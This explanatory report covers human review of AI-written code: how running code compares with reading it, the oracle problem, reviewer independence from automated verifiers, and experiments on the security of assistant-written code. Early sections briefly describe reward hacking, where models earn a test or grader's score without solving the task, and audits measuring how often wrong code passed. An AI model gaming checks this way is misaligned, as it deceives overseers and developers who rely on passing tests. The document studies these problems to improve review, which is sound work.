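# Execution-assisted human review of model-written code

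## What does it mean to review code by running it?

In code review, a person examines a change to a program before the change goes into use. The reviewer can read the code or run it to see what it does. Running it can involve trying an input by hand, writing tests, feeding in random inputs, comparing the outputs with another program's, or inspecting a record of the steps the program took. Review that relies on running the program is called execution-assisted review.

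AI models now write much of the code that reaches reviewers. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* adds that human developers then review this code. Often an automated verifier, meaning a test suite or an AI model acting as judge, has approved the code before a person sees it. The reviewer's contribution then depends on catching mistakes that both the model and the verifier missed. Running the code might help, but it might also lead the reviewer to repeat the earlier checks, with the same inputs and the same mistaken idea of the right answer.

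### Who reviews model-written code, and why

Most of this reviewing happens in ordinary software work. A developer asks an AI agent for a change, and the agent proposes it as a pull request, a set of edits that a person must approve before it joins the project. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms and found that adopting coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% but produced no statistically significant rise in finished software. Review was the bottleneck. It took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

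Under that load, developers still mostly read. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 63% compare the output with the requirements, 56% inspect diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed), and 38% rely on automated tests. Only 20% log or audit what the agent did along the way. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publication LeadDev, described in Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026), 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and a vendor of AI review tools sponsored LeadDev's. Scientists who program seem to rely more on running the code. In *How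 Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of answers described running it to check that it raised no errors.

Companies also pay people to review code in order to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, contractors rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly, so approving a faulty program trains the model to write more like it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied OpenAI's contractors in the GPT-4 period. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example. Although they could run the code, they caught substantially fewer deliberately inserted bugs than AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to missing knowledge of particular software libraries,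 and then to the difficulty of some bugs.

In newer training methods, an automated grader replaces the contractor. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, explain that the model attempts a task, unit tests or an AI judge score the attempt, and the scores are used to update the model. They gathered views from 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that build such tasks, and a top concern was reward hacking, where a model earns the score without solving the task. People therefore spot-check the graded code to find out how often the grader rewarded wrong code.

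Some wrong code passes its tests, so reviewers have errors to find. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined samples from two public training sets and put the share of wrong fixes that had passed their tests at 6.9% and 5.4%. AI models made those judgements, and no person labelled any of the cases. Human labels are also hard to obtain. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a stricter set of tests rejected 2,821 programs that the training tests had rewarded, and a human adjudicator signed written rules for deciding which of them were wrong. Over four versions of the rules, the share judged wrong fell from 69% to 48%. The other rejections had different causes, such as defective extra tests or differences of convention.

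People have run similar checks on benchmarks, which grade models with the same kind of test suite. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents but could not run any tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated grader, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged). Some of the rejections were about style, so this figure does not measure how many changes were faulty.

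### Approval without understanding

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that competent developers may approve code they don't understand because a check has gone missing. A programmer who works on unfamiliar code without AI has to understand it first, because otherwise the change will most likely not work. Spinellis calls this a control gate built into the process. An AI-written change reaches the reviewer after it has passed continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of each change, so it works, at least on those tests, whether or not anybody understands it. Reviewers must therefore assess their own understanding, with no objective sign when they get it wrong.

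Spinellis argues that people are bad at this assessment. One piece of evidence is the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original experiments, students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as can openers and sewing machines. Language models make the assessment harder because they produce likely-looking text, so their faults look plausible, whereas a reviewer who thinks differently from a human author has a fair chance of seeing that author's mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, also leads people to accept wrong suggestions and overlook what the system left out.

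None of this comes from an experiment on code review, so extending it from can openers to pull requests is a conjecture. The surveys are consistent with it. Besides the 58% who miss some of the detail, 51% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed find it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. People who review a colleague's code haven't passed through the control gate either, but the colleague has, whereas with an AI-written change there may be nobody who has.

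Running the code can restore a small part of the check that review is meant to provide. If a reviewer writes down what the program should return, runs it and gets a different result, then either the program or the reviewer's understanding of it is wrong. Rerunning tests that have already passed doesn't reveal such mismatches.

### From a fault to a failure that someone notices

A fault is a mistake in the code, and a failure is the wrong behaviour it produces on a particular input. A faulty program can therefore behave correctly for a long time. Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Virginia, gives the example of a function that should count the zeros in a list but starts at the second item. It returns 0 instead of 1 for the list 0, 4, 6, which is a failure, but correctly returns 1 for 4, 6, 0.

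Finding a fault by execution takes three steps. First, an input must trigger the fault, meaning that the program executes the faulty code and enters a wrong internal state. Second, the output must show the fault. Third, the reviewer must check the output and notice that it is wrong. With the input 4, 6, 0, the second step fails because the skipped item is not a zero, so the count is still correct. Textbooks divide the first step into reaching the fault and "infecting" the program's state, and call the second and third steps propagation and revealing. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) recounts that Li and Offutt added revealing to the list later.

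To notice a wrong output, a reviewer needs an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and allows it to be partial, giving a verdict on only some inputs. A specification, a general rule or an earlier version of the program can serve as the oracle. If none is available, a person who knows what the program is for must judge the output. The paper reports that for most systems in industry, testers have no formal specification or automated oracle and must check the behaviour by hand.

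### One function, six ways to check it

Suppose a model has written a function that splits a bill, in cents, among n people. It uses integer division, which drops any remainder, and charges everyone the result. For 100 cents among 4 people, it correctly returns 25, 25, 25, 25. For 100 cents among 3, it returns 33, 33, 33, which is one cent short. A correct answer would be 34, 33, 33.

What a reviewer finds here depends on the audit format, that is, on what the reviewer receives and has to do.

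| Audit format | What the reviewer does | What it reveals about the bill function |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Studies the code without running it | The division is in plain view. Someone who remembers the remainder finds the fault for every input at once; someone else sees a tidy, plausible line. |
| Running by hand | Tries an input or two and looks at the result | 100 among 4 looks fine. So does 33, 33, 33, unless the reviewer adds it up. |
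| Writing tests | Chooses inputs and writes down the expected outputs | A test that expects 34, 33, 33 fails and exposes the fault. A test of 100 among 4 passes. |
| Fuzzing with a property | Has a tool generate many inputs and check a rule on every output | The rule "the shares add up to the total" breaks on the first bill that does not divide evenly, and most random bills do not. |
| Comparing outputs (differential testing) | Runs two programs on the same inputs and examines where they differ | A program that hands out the leftover cent returns 34, 33, 33. The difference points to the problem without settling which program is right. |
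| Inspecting a trace | Looks through a record of the program's intermediate values and calls | 100 divided by 3 becomes 33, and no later step deals with the leftover cent. |

The adding-up rule accepts some wrong splits. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and sound if all the behaviour it accepts is correct. The rule is complete, since every correct split adds up to the total, but it is not sound, because 100, 0, 0 also adds up to 100. Fuzzing without a property would do much worse. It would find the crash when n is 0, because a crash is a failure under almost any specification, but it could trigger the missing-cent bug thousands of times without reporting it.

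Comparing outputs can also mislead the reviewer. If the second program comes from the same model and contains the same integer division, both return 33, 33, 33 and the reviewer has no difference to examine. Two correct programs can also produce different outputs because they charge the extra cent to different people.

A trace helps with the second of the three steps, when the output must show the fault. In 1981, William Howden counted intermediate traces as a kind of test output, in a passage that the software-testing site DevelopSense quotes. Even on the list where the final count is correct, a trace of the zero-counting function shows the search beginning at the second item, but the reviewer still has to know that it should have begun at the first.

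So running code adds facts about behaviour. A reviewer can see that the function returns 33, 33, 33 for this bill, however well they understand the code. But someone must still choose the inputs and know the right answers, and if the model supplies both, the facts may be of little use. *AI generated tests as ceremony* (2026) makes this argument about tests that a model writes for existing code. A programmer who writes a test before the feature sees it fail first, which is some evidence that the test can detect a missing feature. Nobody has seen a test written afterwards fail, so a pass is hardly any evidence that the code is right. A model that forgot the remainder could well write a test that expects 33, 33, 33, and that test would pass.

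### Independence in numbers

An automated verifier that misses 20% of faulty programs lets 200 out of 1,000 through. A reviewer with a 30% false approval rate would judge 300 of the same 1,000 correct. How many pass both checks?

The answer depends on which 300 programs the reviewer misses. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the verifier's, the reviewer misses 30% of the 200 programs that the verifier missed. Then 60 programs pass both, or 6% of the original thousand (0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06). If the reviewer instead misses 80% of those 200, perhaps because both leave the same unusual inputs untested, 160 programs pass both, or 16%. The reviewer's overall miss rate can still be 30%, since the other 140 misses may be among the 800 programs that the verifier stopped.

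Independence is the degree to which a reviewer's misses do not coincide with those of the model or the verifier. Measuring it requires the reviewer's and the verifier's verdicts on the same programs, because an average false approval rate does not show which programs each one missed. Independence can matter more than average skill. If a reviewer misses 40% of faulty programs, but independently of the verifier, both will approve only 8% of them, half the rate for the more accurate reviewer whose misses overlap with the verifier's. In the bill example, a verifier that tests only bills that divide evenly will pass the faulty function, and so will a reviewer who tries only round numbers like 100 among 4 or 1,000 among 10. A reviewer who tries 100 among 3 will catch the fault.

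The way people organise a review affects this too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed their own judgements before seeing an AI pipeline's analysis. They marked 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks for tests that cover too little of the request, so that an incomplete fix can pass; the pipeline marked 4.1%. The engineers evidently found problems that the pipeline did not. But they reviewed only the 286 of 731 tasks that an automated filter had already flagged, so they never saw any broken task that the filter let through.

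## Do people find more faults by running a program or by reading it?

Running a program is worth a reviewer's time only if it reveals faults that reading would miss, or reveals faults sooner than reading would. Researchers have compared the two methods since the 1970s, mostly on short programs that people wrote, and their results conflict.

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) asked 32 professional programmers and 42 students to look for faults in four programs: a text formatter, a routine that plots points on a grid, a set of operations on lists, and a database of bibliographic references. The professionals wrote ground software for satellites at NASA and one of its contractors. The programs were 145 to 365 lines long and had 34 faults in total. Some faults dated from the original development, and the experimenters added others.

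Each person worked on three of the programs and used a different technique on each:

- **Code reading.** Readers worked by "stepwise abstraction". They started with the smallest pieces of the code, wrote down what each piece did, and combined these descriptions until they had one for the whole program. Then they compared it with the specification. They never ran anything.
- **Specification-based testing** (the paper's term is functional testing). These testers did not see the code. They divided the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, and picked inputs from each class and from the boundaries between classes. For the bill-splitting function, bills that divide evenly and bills that leave a remainder would be two such classes.
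- **Coverage-based testing** (structural testing). These testers had the code but no specification, and added inputs until their tests had executed every statement, or nearly every one. Only then did they receive the specification and check the outputs against it.

The table gives the average number of faults that each group found per program.

| Group | Code reading | Specification-based testing | Coverage-based testing |
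|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students, 1982 | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
| 13 students, 1983 | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |
| 32 professionals, 1984 | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |

Among the professionals, readers found an estimated 1.24 more faults per program than testers did (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75). That figure averages a lead of about 0.6 faults over specification-based testing and a much larger lead over coverage-based testing. Readers also found faults faster, at 3.3 an hour compared with 1.8 for either kind of testing. Familiarity with reading code can't explain these results, because the professionals had mainly used specification-based testing at work and believed it was the most effective of the three methods.

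The students showed no such advantage for reading. In the 1982 group, readers and specification-based testers did equally well, and both found about one more fault per program than coverage-based testers. In the small 1983 group, no technique was significantly better than another. Experience may explain why the students differed from the professionals, since the professionals averaged ten years and the students less than two. But the groups also used different programming languages and worked on different selections of the four programs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether experience was the cause. Across all 74 people, readers found 54% of the faults and specification-based testers found 55%.

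### Different techniques, different faults

Readers did best on interface faults, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about something outside it. They found about 47% of these faults, while specification-based testers found 31% and coverage-based testers found 25%. Basili and Selby suggest that combining descriptions of a program's parts reveals such mismatches.

The text formatter had a fault of this kind. It filled its empty input buffer with the letter z and later treated a z in the first position as a sign that the buffer was still empty, so it ignored any line of text that began with z. A reader can find both halves of this mistake in the code, but a tester has to try a line that begins with z, which nothing in the specification suggests doing.

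Control faults make a program take the wrong path for some input. Specification-based testers found about 67% of them, while coverage-based testers found 49% and readers 43%. One control fault made the formatter print a blank before the first word of almost any text, so anyone who ran the program had a chance to see it.

People using coverage-based testing often missed faults of omission, where necessary code is absent. In 44% of cases, they found none of the omissions in their program. A tester who aims to execute every existing statement has no reason to look for missing ones. For example, splitting 100 cents among 4 people executes every line of the bill-splitting function without exposing the missing step for handling leftover cents.

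### Failures on the screen that nobody reported

The testers ran the programs through software that secretly saved all their inputs. The experimenters could therefore work out which faults had shown up in each tester's output, whether or not the tester reported them.

On average, the testers' inputs made 68% of the faults visible, and the testers reported 70.3% of those. Multiplying the two shares suggests that a typical tester found about 48% of the faults. Testers missed the rest partly because their inputs did not reveal them and partly because they overlooked wrong outputs. Executing the code was not the obstacle, since the professionals' tests reached 97% of the statements on average, and the share of statements reached did not correlate with the number of faults found.

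Some of the overlooked failures were trivial. One of the formatter's error messages read "word to long", and most testers of that program made it appear without reporting the misspelling. But testers also failed to report about a fifth of the control faults and nearly a fifth of the interface faults after making them visible. Everyone had the specification by the time they judged the outputs, so they had an oracle of sorts, but they had to check each output against it by hand.

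Earlier experiments found the same weakness. Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, describe a 1976 experiment by William Hetzel, whose 39 participants noticed only about half of the failures their tests had revealed. In a 1978 experiment by Glenford Myers, 59 software developers at IBM also overlooked many revealed failures. On average, they found a third of the 15 faults in a single program of 63 statements.

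So testers who miss a fault often do so at the third step of finding it by execution, which is noticing that the output is wrong. A reviewer who runs model-written code and looks over the results can have evidence of a fault on the screen and still approve the program.

### Knowing how much one has missed

At the end of each session, the professionals estimated what share of the program's faults they had found. Across the three techniques they guessed 75% on average, and the true figure was 50%. (Studies of people who program with AI assistants have also found overconfidence.)

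The techniques differed in how well the estimates tracked the results. For readers, the correlation between the estimated and the actual share was .79, where 1 means perfect tracking and 0 means none. It was .57 for coverage-based testers, and there was no significant correlation for specification-based testers.

A plausible reason is that readers know which parts of the code gave them trouble, while testers who can't see the code have little way to tell which parts their inputs didn't run. The readers also had to write down what each piece of code did, which makes gaps in understanding harder to ignore. Spinellis's worry that reviewers misjudge their own understanding may therefore apply less to this kind of reading than to skimming a diff. The readers could still have been overconfident, because estimates can correlate well with results even if they are all too high.

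A reader who feels unsure about a program probably has a reason to continue. Feeling finished is a much weaker reason for a specification-based tester to stop, and the tester may need some other measure of how thorough the tests were.

### Replications that favour neither, and one that favours testing

Neither of the two experiments before Basili and Selby's found an advantage for reading. Hetzel's readers did worse than his testers. Myers found no significant difference in the number of faults found, although his reviewers worked in teams of three and took the most time per fault. Basili and Selby point out that neither experiment used their reading method. That may explain Myers's result, since his teams had no prescribed method, but it is a less convincing explanation of Hetzel's. According to Lott and Rombach, Hetzel's readers, like Basili and Selby's, characterised the smallest pieces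 of code first and then combined them.

Erik Kamsties and Christopher Lott repeated the later experiment in Germany with 50 students, in two runs, and also asked participants to find the fault in the code behind each failure they noticed. Lott and Rombach report that in the second run, the three techniques did not differ significantly in the share of failures people observed, and participants again detected only about half of the defects. Specification-based testers were the fastest overall. Code readers took a long time to notice that something was wrong, but then needed very little extra time to locate the fault because they had already been working in the code. That helps a reviewer who must explain the problem to whoever will repair it, but not one who only has to accept or reject the program.

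*An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (Roper, Wood and Miller, 1997) describes another replication, with 47 students and small C programs. The techniques again had broadly similar results, and which one did best depended on the program and its faults.

The largest set of replications clearly favored testing over reading. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) reports eight runs of the experiment at four universities in Spain and Uruguay, with more than 450 students. Specification-based testing scored 79% on average and coverage-based testing 78%, while reading scored 47% in the six replications that included it.

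Most of that gap may come from the scoring. Testers received credit for a fault if they had produced a test case able to expose it, whereas readers had to report the fault. The testing scores therefore don't reflect whether testers noticed the failures, and Basili and Selby's testers missed 30% of the visible faults. If the students had overlooked failures at the same rate, their score would fall from 79% to about 56%, and their lead over reading would fall from 32 percentage points to 9. This correction is rough because the rate comes from other people and other programs, but it suggests that the study is better evidence about choosing inputs than about finding faults.

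Coverage-based testing also did better here than in the 1980s, perhaps because the students had the stricter target of covering every branch, meaning both outcomes of every decision in the code. If a program does something extra only when a condition is true, one test where it is true executes every statement, but covering every branch also requires a test where the condition is false.

### Why the winner changes from program to program

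Each experiment used only a few programs, and the results for reading seem to depend especially on which ones. In Juristo and colleagues' replications, readers did much worse than testers on two of the three programs and only slightly worse on the third, which manages a tree-shaped data structure. One of the other two is similar to the tree program in size and purpose, and the researchers found no feature of the code that explained the difference. They suspect that the particular faults in the tree program were easier for readers to spot.

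Fault type has not reliably explained this variation. Juristo and colleagues put the same seven kinds of fault into every program, such as a missing initialisation or a wrong condition, and found that two faults of the same kind could behave quite differently in different programs. A fault that students at one site found easy could be hard for students at another. The two testing techniques were equally effective whatever the type of fault. The experiment included no interface faults, so it did not test the advantage that readers had earlier shown on them. Still, even a reviewer who knew the fault type in advance, which is unlikely, would be unwise to choose between reading and running the program on that basis alone.

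When a program runs, one fault can hide another, for example by ending the run before the second fault has any effect. Vallespir, Moreno and colleagues report in *Towards a Framework to Compare Formal Experiments that Evaluate Testing Techniques* that such hiding affected reading less than testing in an experiment by Juristo and Vegas with 196 students. In a follow-up with 46 students, reading did worse than both kinds of testing for every type of fault.

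The testers' experience also matters. At the Uruguayan site, where students had hardly any programming experience, coverage-based testing did worse than specification-based testing. This is plausible because coverage-based testing requires testers to understand the code well enough to make a run follow a chosen path.

### How much the finds overlap

The experiments also offer some encouraging evidence that different techniques and different people find different faults. Roper and colleagues found that the techniques were consistently much more effective in combination than alone, which could not happen if they all exposed the same faults. In Juristo and colleagues' data, each fault was detected by some of the students, though no technique came close to detecting all the faults. Two people using the same technique can therefore complement each other.

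Security researchers have made a similar comparison on larger programs. In penetration testing, a person or a tool attacks a running system to find weaknesses, usually without looking at the code. *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) examined nine versions of the same web application, written by different teams. Manual review of the code found 71 vulnerabilities and an automated penetration-testing tool found 39, but only 19 were on both lists. The tool found 20 that the reviewer had missed.

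*One Technique Is Not Enough* (Austin and Williams, 2011) compared four methods of finding vulnerabilities in electronic health record systems: two forms of manual penetration testing, an automated penetration-testing tool, and static analysis, in which a tool inspects code without running it. Hardly any vulnerabilities were found by more than one method. Because a tool did the reading, the result is more about the difference between inspecting code and attacking a running system than about human readers.

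If two methods find few of the same faults, there are probably many that neither has found. Both security studies compared methods that look at quite different things, so a reviewer whose tests resemble the model's can't expect the same benefit from combining the two.

### Beginners reading a model's code

A more recent experiment gives a baseline for reading model-written code. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students from introductory programming courses on short Python functions by Code Llama, some correct and some incorrect. Code Llama was among the strongest publicly available code models when the researchers designed the study in June 2024.

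Each student did five tasks. In each, they read a description of what a function should do and predicted the right output for three inputs. Then they read the model's code, without being able to run it, and predicted what it would return for the same inputs. Students succeeded in 32.5% of 160 attempts. Their difficulties included unfamiliar Python syntax, language barriers for those whose first language was not English, and automation bias.

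Running the code would have spared these students the second prediction, but they would still have needed the first as their oracle. No students in the experiment ran the code, so it can't show how many more faults they would have caught by doing so. The experiment also had no human-written functions for comparison, and beginners might have struggled just as much with those.

One of the faulty functions was supposed to reverse each word in a list and sort the result. It did both, then reversed the words again. A comment above the extra step described it accurately. Comments like this help a reader follow the code, but they can also make an unnecessary step look intended.

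### From the 1980s programs to model-written code

Basili and Selby's programs had no comments, which the researchers considered the worst case for readers. They expected helpful comments to improve reading, particularly comments on the purpose of each segment. Models can generate many such comments. But if a model's code is based on a wrong interpretation of the task, its comments may well contain the same error, and a reader who relies on them loses some of the independence that stepwise abstraction provides.

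The readers also had far more time per line than most reviewers do now. The professionals spent an average of 2.75 hours on each program, the longest of which had 365 lines. OpenAI's contractors spent around fifty minutes on an example, and a developer with a queue of pull requests is unlikely to write out a description of every segment. The professionals' results therefore show how well careful reading can work on a small program. They are weak evidence about skimming a large change, and they don't show whether reading or running loses more of its effectiveness as programs grow.

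The faults probably differ most. Nobody had first used a test suite to catch the obvious mistakes in the 1980s programs. The list program reported every list as one item shorter than it was, and the plotting routine mislabelled its axes. Today, ordinary tests would catch the first fault before a person saw the code. Faults that survive an automated verifier are more likely to resemble the line beginning with z, which works for nearly every input anyone would think to try. On such code, both readers and testers would probably find a smaller share of the faults than they did in these experiments.

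## Why did people who could run assistant-written code still overrate its security?

Security faults are hard to find by running a program, because the program can do everything its users want and still let an attacker in. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on how people judge such code, which dates from 2022. The researchers gave 47 people, 85% of them students, a series of short programming problems and told them the problems were security-related. Thirty-three people had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 worked without one.

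Both groups could run their code and see the output in the software they worked in, and everyone could also search the web. The participants were authors more than reviewers, but deciding whether to submit an assistant's suggestion is a small review.

The table gives the share of participants whose answer to each task was secure. The researchers dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague.

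| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message with a given key (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one directory (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

On the database task, the usual flaw was SQL injection, which lets an attacker enter database commands in an ordinary field such as a name. According to the paper's text, 36% of assistant users left this flaw in their code, compared with 7% of the others, a significant difference (p = .041). But in its table of results, the figure for the others is 21%, or three people out of 14 instead of one, and the difference would then not be significant.

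After each task, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. On average, assistant users gave higher ratings on all five tasks. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, though the 2.0 comes from only two people.

### Two people who tested their code

Participant 1008 had programmed for 44 years but had never taken a security class. He asked the assistant for the message-signing function and got code that would not run because it lacked a library import. He worked out from the error messages which library it needed, wrote some tests, and submitted an insecure answer after they passed.

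The most common fault on this task was an unsafe source of random numbers, which came with the library the assistant chose. This kind of signature depends on a secret random number, and anyone who can predict it can work out the signing key. The signatures are still valid, so a test that signs a message and then checks the signature will pass.

Participant 1045, who had programmed for one year, worked on the C task. The assistant first gave her JavaScript, then C code that left the commas out of the number, and she fixed each problem by adding a few words to her prompt. Her tests did not reveal that the final version reserved too little memory for its result. In C, text ends with an extra, invisible character, so the nine characters of "7,000,000" take up ten bytes. If a program reserves only nine, the tenth is written to memory meant for something else, and the text on the screen may still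 look correct.

Running the code did help both of them. He found the missing import and she found the missing commas. Perhaps these repairs also made the finished programs feel better checked than they were, but the experiment did not test that. Perry and colleagues also did not report how often each group ran its code, so we can't tell whether people who tested more were more confident or wrote safer programs.

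### Why a passing run is weak evidence of security

An ordinary test checks that code does something wanted, and a tester can confirm with one run that, for example, a permitted file opens. Security requires that the code never do something unwanted, such as open a forbidden file, whatever anybody types in. No number of runs on ordinary inputs can confirm this, because an attacker can pick an input that no ordinary user would try.

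The directory task shows how this works. It asked for a function that opens the file at a given path, but never a file outside the directory "/safedir". Participant 1004 first asked the assistant for a function that opens files, and then added the restriction to his prompt. The assistant returned a function that refuses any path that does not begin with "/safedir", and he submitted it. Here is how such a check handles five paths:

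| Path | Result | Is this right? |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | Opens | Yes |
| /etc/passwd | Refuses | Yes |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | Opens | No. The two dots mean "go up one directory", so the path leads out of /safedir. |
| /safedir/shortcut | Opens | No, if "shortcut" is a link to a file somewhere else. |
| /safedir-private/keys.txt | Opens | No. This is another directory whose name happens to start with the same letters. |

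Most people testing the function would try something like /safedir/notes.txt and /etc/passwd. They would see it open the permitted file and refuse the forbidden one, and would naturally conclude that the restriction works.

Suppose a reviewer has 100 such functions to check and 70 of them have this hole. If the reviewer tries only those two paths, all 100 functions pass, and the chance that any one of them is insecure is still 70%, because those paths test only whether a function opens files. If the reviewer also tried the path with the two dots, all 70 insecure functions would fail.

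The usual fix is to find the file a path actually leads to before checking whether that file is inside the directory. According to Perry and colleagues, participants who solved the task securely tended to know this already or to find it on the web, and assistant users may have been less likely to search. Nearly three quarters of the assistant users guarded against neither the dots nor the links, but so did half of the people without an assistant.

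Even when an input triggers a security fault, the output may not show it. Participant 1045's program may well have written past the end of its memory during her tests without any visible sign. Programmers can detect such errors with a sanitizer, which reports illegal memory use while a program runs, but only if an input triggers them.

Recognising a security failure can take specialist knowledge. Participant 1010, who had 48 years of programming experience and had taken a security class, submitted encryption code that did not return the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient detect tampering. The program encrypted texts correctly, so only a person who expected a tag would notice that it was missing. Fuzzing can generate thousands of hostile inputs, but it doesn't tell a reviewer that the output should include a tag.

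### Weaknesses in code that passed its tests

If ordinary tests reveal little about security, code that passes them should have about as many weaknesses as code that fails. Figures from another early experiment fit this prediction. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to complete 11 functions for a shopping list in C. Half of the students received suggestions from a smaller Codex model, and all of them got the same basic tests to run. Three of the researchers then read the submissions together, function by function, and recorded every weakness they found.

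The table shows the average number of severe weaknesses per function, counting as severe any type on a published list of the 25 most dangerous. The last row comes from subtracting the functions that passed from all those that compiled into a runnable program.

| Functions | With suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled and passed the basic tests | 2.24 | 2.14 |
| Compiled but failed them | 2.16 | 2.00 |

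Functions that passed had no fewer severe weaknesses than functions that failed. The comparison is rough, since some functions were harder than others both to get right and to make safe. The researchers also counted strictly. For example, they recorded a weakness wherever a function did not check for a null pointer, even if the rest of the program might never pass it one.

But some of the weaknesses were plainly dangerous. One student submitted a function the assistant had suggested for turning a list item into text. It passed the basic tests but copied the item's name into a buffer of limited size without checking the name's length. A user who entered a very long name could overwrite other memory. The size limit was near the top of the file the student was editing, so a careful reader could have found the problem without running the code.

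Sandoval and colleagues found little sign that the assistant made security worse. Students with suggestions averaged slightly fewer severe weaknesses per line of code than students without them. The researchers could rule out a rate more than 10% higher in the assisted group for functions that compiled (p = .04), but narrowly missed the usual threshold for functions that passed the tests (p = .06). Students in the assisted group wrote about 60% of the code themselves and introduced 63% of the weaknesses.

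The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because they overlap only on C, where Perry and colleagues' result was also inconclusive. Their assistant users were somewhat more likely to give a secure answer to the C task, but significantly more likely to introduce integer overflows, in which a calculation exceeds the largest number the program can store. The larger gaps were all in Python and JavaScript.

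### How strong is the evidence against the assistant?

The percentages in the 2022 experiment are based on very few people. On the message-signing task, 3% was one person out of 33 and 21% was three out of 14. On the directory task, four people in each group gave a secure answer.

Perry and colleagues also ran a regression that adjusted for programming experience, security training and student status. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, the assistant had no significant effect on any single task. For all five tasks together, the estimate pointed towards less secure code, with a p-value of .056, just above the conventional .05 threshold. So the experiment gives some evidence that this assistant made people's code less secure, but does not establish it.

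The evidence on confidence is even weaker. The paper gives average ratings without a significance test. It also reports that people with secure answers trusted the assistant less than those with insecure answers. For message signing, the average trust ratings were 1.0 and 3.53, but only one assistant user had a secure answer, so the 1.0 is one person's rating.

A third early study, *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), found a benefit. Its 25 participants, 19 of them graduate students, wrote C code with and without GitHub's Copilot. According to the summary in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), Copilot use was associated with more secure solutions to the harder problems and made no difference on the easier ones.

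### Does the overconfidence persist with later models?

Later experiments have found that people still overrate the security of their code, but they do so without an assistant too.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing site for *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. Each did one Java task with Copilot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time, and another without AI. They knew that the researchers would assess security. Copilot clearly helped them write working code. On the harder task, which involved getting permission to read a Gmail account, 20 of 22 developers succeeded with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it.

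None of the programs was fully secure. Yet when the researchers asked participants whether they had solved the task securely, only 3 of the 44 answers given after using Copilot were "no", compared with 8 of the answers given after working without it. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these answers.

The easier task was to connect securely to a server, and all 44 programs connected. None of them checked that the name on the server's certificate, its digital proof of identity, matched the intended server. A developer who runs such a program against the real server sees a successful connection with or without the check. Running the program would expose the fault only if the developer set up an impostor server with a valid certificate for another name. The researchers found the fault by reading the code and checking it against a list of known mistakes.

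Only two participants deliberately raised security in their prompts. Mousavi and colleagues later returned to 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code to follow good security practice. It corrected 13 of the 14 outdated or unspecified protocol versions and 42% of the missing name checks. On the Gmail task, it neither fixed nor mentioned several of the faults. Asking the model directly was therefore worthwhile, but a reviewer who relied on its answer would have missed the same faults it did.

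In a larger experiment, Jost and colleagues asked 159 developers to each write the login and link-management functions of a small web application in Python, and to pay attention to security. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version, then called Gemini Advanced. The researchers checked the 138 working programs for five kinds of vulnerability and gave each program a point for every kind it avoided.

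| Group | Security score (out of 5) | Own rating of security (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.81 | 5.23 |
| Free Gemini | 2.07 | 5.41 |
| Paid Gemini | 2.26 | 5.48 |

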